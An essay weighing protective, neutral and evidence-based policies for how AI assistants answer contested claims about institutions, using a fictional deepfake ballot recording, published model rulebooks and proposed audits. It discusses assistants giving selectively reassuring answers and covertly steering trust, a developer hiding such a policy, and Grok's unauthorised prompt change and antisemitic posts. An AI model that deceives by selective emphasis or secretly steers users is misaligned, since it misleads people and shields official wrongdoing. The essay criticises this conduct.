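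Under a neutral policy, an assistant lists the main views without judging between them. The best argument for this policy is that it limits the power of AI companies. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a discussion of its public rulebook for its models, OpenAI opposes AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few". A company that decided which institutions deserved trust, and built that decision into an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people, would have a lot of that control. Neutrality may also help keep people on both sides listening to an assistant. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT changed people's minds less when they had read that it favoured the party they opposed.

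Under an evidence policy, an assistant reports what the evidence supports and how strongly, regardless of how this affects trust. Its answer depends on what the institution did, so an inquiry tends to raise trust in a sound office and lower it in a failing one, which keeps trust warranted, though not always high.

### One recording and three replies

Two days after an election in a fictional county, an anonymous account posts a 40-second audio recording. A voice that sounds like the election director's says that staff threw away the last two boxes of ballots and nobody will miss them. The leading candidate is 310 votes ahead, and two boxes would hold about 600 ballots.

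The director calls the recording a deepfake but offers no evidence. Two detection tools disagree, and nobody has produced the original file. In 41 of the county's 44 precincts, or voting districts, the published records show the same number of ballots as voters who signed in. The other three have not published their records. Suppose one in ten recordings with this much evidence would turn out to be genuine.

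A voter asks an assistant whether officials threw away ballots. A protective reply might be:

> The election director says this recording is fake, and nobody has verified it. Elections here have several safeguards, including observers from both parties and a check of the results before they become final. The county's website has the latest official figures. I'd think carefully before sharing the recording.

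A neutral reply might be:

> The losing candidate's supporters say this recording shows that officials threw away ballots. The director says it is a deepfake, and the leading candidate's campaign calls it a smear. Detection tools have given different results. You may want to read several sources and decide for yourself.

An evidence reply might be:

> Probably not, but some of the records that could settle this are missing. I think there is about a 10 percent chance that the recording is genuine. It comes from an anonymous account, and nobody has produced the original file. The director denies it but has given no evidence. In 41 of 44 precincts, the number of ballots matches the number of voters who signed in. The other three have not published their records, and a shortage of about 600 ballots there would change my answer. I last checked at 5 p.m. on 6 November.

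Every sentence in the protective reply is true, but it leaves out the three missing precincts, which a worried voter most needs to know about. In the table, each reply is judged after the last records come out. Those records show 600 more voters than ballots if the recording is genuine, and equal numbers if it is fake.

| Reply | If the recording is genuine | If the recording is fake |
|---|---|---|
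| Protective | It supported a false denial and gave readers no reason to look at the missing records. | It left readers with the right belief, but would have done so whatever the truth was. |
| Neutral | It kept the allegation alive but didn't help anyone test it. | It treated a forgery and an accurate denial as equals. |
| Evidence | Its estimate was too low, but it told readers where the shortage would appear. | It left some readers worried until the records came out. |

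The protective reply is almost as accurate as the evidence reply, because most of the recordings are fake. Suppose that 10 out of 100 such recordings are genuine, and that readers take the protective reply to mean a 1 percent chance that a recording is genuine and the neutral reply to mean 50 percent. The Brier scores (lower is better) would be 0.098 for the protective reply, 0.25 for the neutral reply and 0.09 for the evidence reply. The protective reply does harm in the ten genuine cases, where an official has broken the law and the assistant helps to hide it.

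### The case for protecting trust

People need some shared facts before they can accept losing an election. If half the voters in a county think officials destroyed ballots, the losing side has little reason to accept the result and try again next time. An assistant that repeats every doubt about the election could make this distrust worse.

But the losing candidate's supporters most need convincing, and they are the least likely to take the director's word. Matching records from 41 precincts, which their own party's observers could check, give them a better reason to accept the result. The protective policy may also achieve little. In the 2026 experiment by Linegar and colleagues, refuting election rumours in advance raised confidence in the national count only slightly.

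A second argument is that people can create doubt faster than institutions can answer it. Someone with a voice generator can make 20 fake recordings in an afternoon, and an election office may need days to answer each one. If an assistant gives each recording a 10 percent chance of being genuine, and readers treat the recordings as unrelated, they will conclude that at least one has an 88 percent chance of being real (1 − 0.9²⁰). A forger could then discredit any office by posting enough fakes.

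This is a good argument against using a fixed estimate, but it doesn't justify the protective policy. Suppose 10 in every 100 such recordings used to be genuine, and forgers now post 20 times as many fakes. The genuine share falls to 10 in 1,810, or about 0.6 percent. An assistant that lowers its starting estimate to match will see about a 10 percent chance that at least one of the 20 is real, the same as for a single recording before the fakes increased. The number of accusations then adds almost nothing to the case against the office.

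A genuine recording posted during the flood also starts at the lower estimate of 0.6 percent, so a guilty official benefits from other people's forgeries. An assistant can limit this harm by looking for evidence that a forger can't easily produce, such as the sign-in records.

### The case against protecting trust

The most obvious objection to a policy of protecting trust in institutions is that it shields wrongdoing. Courts and auditors often depend on someone complaining and being believed, so defenders of the policy can't assume that these bodies will find the real cases. In the British Post Office scandal, many sub-postmasters said the Post Office had told them that nobody else was having trouble with the computer system. An assistant that reassured each of them separately would have made it harder for them to discover that they shared a problem.

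A more careful defender of this approach would have the assistant protect trust only in institutions that deserve it. To identify them, the assistant would have to check whether an office publishes its records, answers challenges and admits mistakes. In doing so, it would already be following the evidence policy, and it could simply tell the user what it found.

Critics also argue that the assistant will lose its own credibility when someone exposes a false reassurance, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Warren and colleagues found that a wrong answer lowered trust in a chatbot about three times as much as a right answer raised it. At that ratio, an assistant would still gain trust overall if nine of every ten reassurances were right. This comparison is crude because each participant saw only one answer.

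Users would probably react more strongly if they learned that the reassurance was a policy. If the assistant gives the reassurance whether or not an office is sound, it is almost no evidence, much like a denial from an official body that always denies fault. Anyone who knew about the policy would have good reason to ignore the reassurance, even when the office was innocent, so the policy works best when people don't know about it.

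Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, offers a test for this kind of influence. Anthropic regards it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. A developer could pass this test by announcing its policy of protecting trust in institutions, but the policy would then lose much of its effect.

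The last objection concerns scale. If a million people each ask a different adviser about a recording, and each adviser has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, about 100,000 people get a wrong answer and the other 900,000 can correct them. If they all ask one assistant that is wrong about one recording in ten, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them get a wrong answer. The average number misled is the same, but when the assistant is wrong, hardly anyone is in a position to correct the error.

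Under any policy, including the evidence policy, an assistant can give many people the same wrong answer. A widely used assistant can also spread a correct answer to a million people, and rival assistants disagree often enough that they don't yet behave like a single adviser. Under the evidence policy, the reply cites records that a reporter or a losing candidate can check without using AI, so one person can discover an error and tell the others.

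Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message, then choosing the best reply for all of them. For the county recording, those people might include a frightened voter, an activist looking for a quotation and a clerk who knows what happened to the boxes. The protective reply may calm the voter, but it gives the clerk no sign that the missing records matter.

### Where the other policies still help

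The evidence policy is the best of the three for questions of fact, but some questions also depend on values. If someone asks whether voters should have to show identification, the facts about fraud and turnout bear on the answer but don't settle it, because people also disagree about how to weigh access against security. An assistant can reasonably list the main views on a question like this.

People rarely seem to ask AI assistants how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of American conversations. They more often asked for information that could help them decide for themselves, such as where candidates stood on an issue.

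An assistant can also protect a procedure without defending the people who run it. It can explain how to request a recount, when the deadline is and how to submit evidence of missing ballots. That helps an honest election office show that its count was right and the public catch a dishonest one. An assistant shouldn't bring up an unsupported rumour with someone who asked only where to vote.

An assistant always has to leave some facts out, so a developer could follow a protective policy and call it an evidence policy. A single reply would rarely reveal this. To detect it, outsiders would have to know the developer's rules and then test the assistant on both guilty and innocent institutions.

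### What companies and governments tell assistants to do

Published rules differ in how they treat official positions and in whom they bind.

| Rules | Date | Whom they cover | Main rule on contested facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | January 2026 | General-access Claude models | State uncertainty accurately, even when officials disagree |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 29 October 2026 | OpenAI's models | Be objective unless the user asks for one side |
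| xAI's instructions for Grok | First published in May 2025 and changed that July | Grok's replies on X | Be sceptical of authority and the media |
| US executive order and guidance | July and December 2025 | Language models that federal agencies buy | Seek the truth and be ideologically neutral |
| China's interim measures | In force since August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in China | Uphold "core socialist values" |

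Anthropic's rules are closest to the evidence policy. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It counts "selective emphasis" as a form of deception, which would rule out the protective reply about the ballots. It also objects to deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice", so the neutral reply would be hard to defend too.

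The constitution also contains parts of the other two policies. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and try to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". A developer could apply that phrase to any recording that people still dispute. Claude should also generally try to preserve democratic institutions, but Anthropic mainly wants it to avoid taking part in harm to them. Anthropic tells it to judge power by whether people gained it fairly, are accountable for it and use it openly, and a director who secretly threw away ballots would fail all three tests.

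*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes the January text as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. This could help with cases nobody foresaw, but it makes Claude's answers harder to predict. The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative American campaign group, complained that the constitution barely explains how Claude identifies disinformation or unreliable websites. The complaint is fair as far as the constitution goes, because outsiders can't check whether Claude applies a standard consistently unless they know what the standard is.

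More recently, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it shouldn't tell people what they want to hear. In February 2025 OpenAI had placed similar rules under the heading "Seek the truth together".

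Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. According to one passage he quotes, a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" is "substituting its own judgment" for people's. That counts against secretly steering people towards trust. But when a fact is still unsettled, "objective" could describe either the neutral reply or the evidence reply. Most of the rules are also defaults that users and developers can change, so a business could build a more one-sided assistant on the same model.

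xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The published text told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July xAI told it to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. After Grok posted antisemitic messages that month, xAI removed the line about political incorrectness.

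An assistant is right not to defer blindly to officials, such as an election director who offers only a denial. But general suspicion of authority can also cause errors. An assistant that discounts everything from an election office may discount the precinct records too, even though the losing party's observers can check them.

The American requirements come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 and guidance that the White House budget office issued that December. They apply to models that federal agencies buy, not directly to the assistants the public uses. The order requires models that "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" and that do not favour "ideological dogmas". The first requirement fits the evidence reply well, but enforcing it is a problem because an agency could end up judging whether a model's answer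 about that agency is biased.

China's rules for generative AI come closest to a policy of protecting trust in institutions, though they protect the state whether or not it has earned that trust. They ban false information and content that incites people to subvert state power or damages the country's image. A draft from April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final text requires providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable. An assistant can't report official wrongdoing freely under rules like these, so its reassurances are weak evidence that the state has done nothing wrong.

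### Who could check whether a company follows its rules?

Anthropic argues that publishing the rules for Claude lets people tell which of its behaviours are intended. But a company can publish good rules and still train a model that breaks them. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. In the web introduction to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the document and promises to be open about the differences. It adds that some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so anyone checking whether a model follows it needs to know which model people are using.

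Outsiders also need to know when the rules change. Mowshowitz could compare two versions of the Model Spec because OpenAI keeps them public and lists changes. xAI's published instructions allow a similar comparison, but they don't describe Grok's training, and readers have to trust that xAI is using the version it published. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of changing the constitution or who has to approve changes.

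Companies can also publish tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. Other researchers can examine a published test, but a company that writes its own questions may choose easy ones. Mowshowitz similarly argues that many examples in the new Model Spec have such obvious answers that they give little guidance on difficult cases.

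A test can also measure the wrong thing. In November 2025 Anthropic released one that gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the answers. This can detect favouritism towards a party, but a model that protected every official equally could still do well. China's technical standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. These limits are strict, but a company can meet them by following the state's wishes.

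A test of the three policies would need both true and false allegations. Researchers could write 100 case files about invented institutions, half of them guilty, and give the assistant only the evidence available in the first few days. They would then compare the average chance of wrongdoing the assistant stated for the guilty institutions and for the innocent ones.

| Assistant | Average estimate, guilty institutions | Average estimate, innocent institutions |
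|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 60% | 20% |
| Protects institutions | 10% | 8% |
| Distrusts institutions | 75% | 72% |

These figures are only illustrations, but they show what to look for. The assistant that follows the evidence gives very different estimates for the two groups, while the other two barely distinguish between them. Researchers could also change only the country or party in a file, which should hardly affect the estimate. The cases have to be invented or very recent, because a model's training data may include how an old scandal ended.

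Outside auditors could run such tests with secret questions, so companies couldn't train their models on the answers. They should test the product the public uses, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all objected to findings that relied on the developer channel. They would also need to see internal instructions and a sample of real conversations with personal details removed. European Union law already requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The companies pay for those audits, which gives auditors a reason to avoid offending them.

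A public log of corrections would show what errors an assistant makes outside tests. For each serious error, a company could record what the assistant said, when it learned of the error and when it fixed it, roughly how many people saw the wrong answer, and whether anyone told them it was wrong. If 45 of 50 logged errors had favoured the official account, that would suggest a bias towards protecting institutions. It wouldn't prove one, because people may report some kinds of error more often than others.

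No single auditor is suitable for every question. A government has a conflict of interest in judging whether an assistant is too favorable to governments, and a company has one in evaluating its own assistant. Election offices deal with a similar problem by letting observers from rival parties watch the same count. An audit of an assistant could likewise include people who distrust each other, all with access to the same questions and answers.
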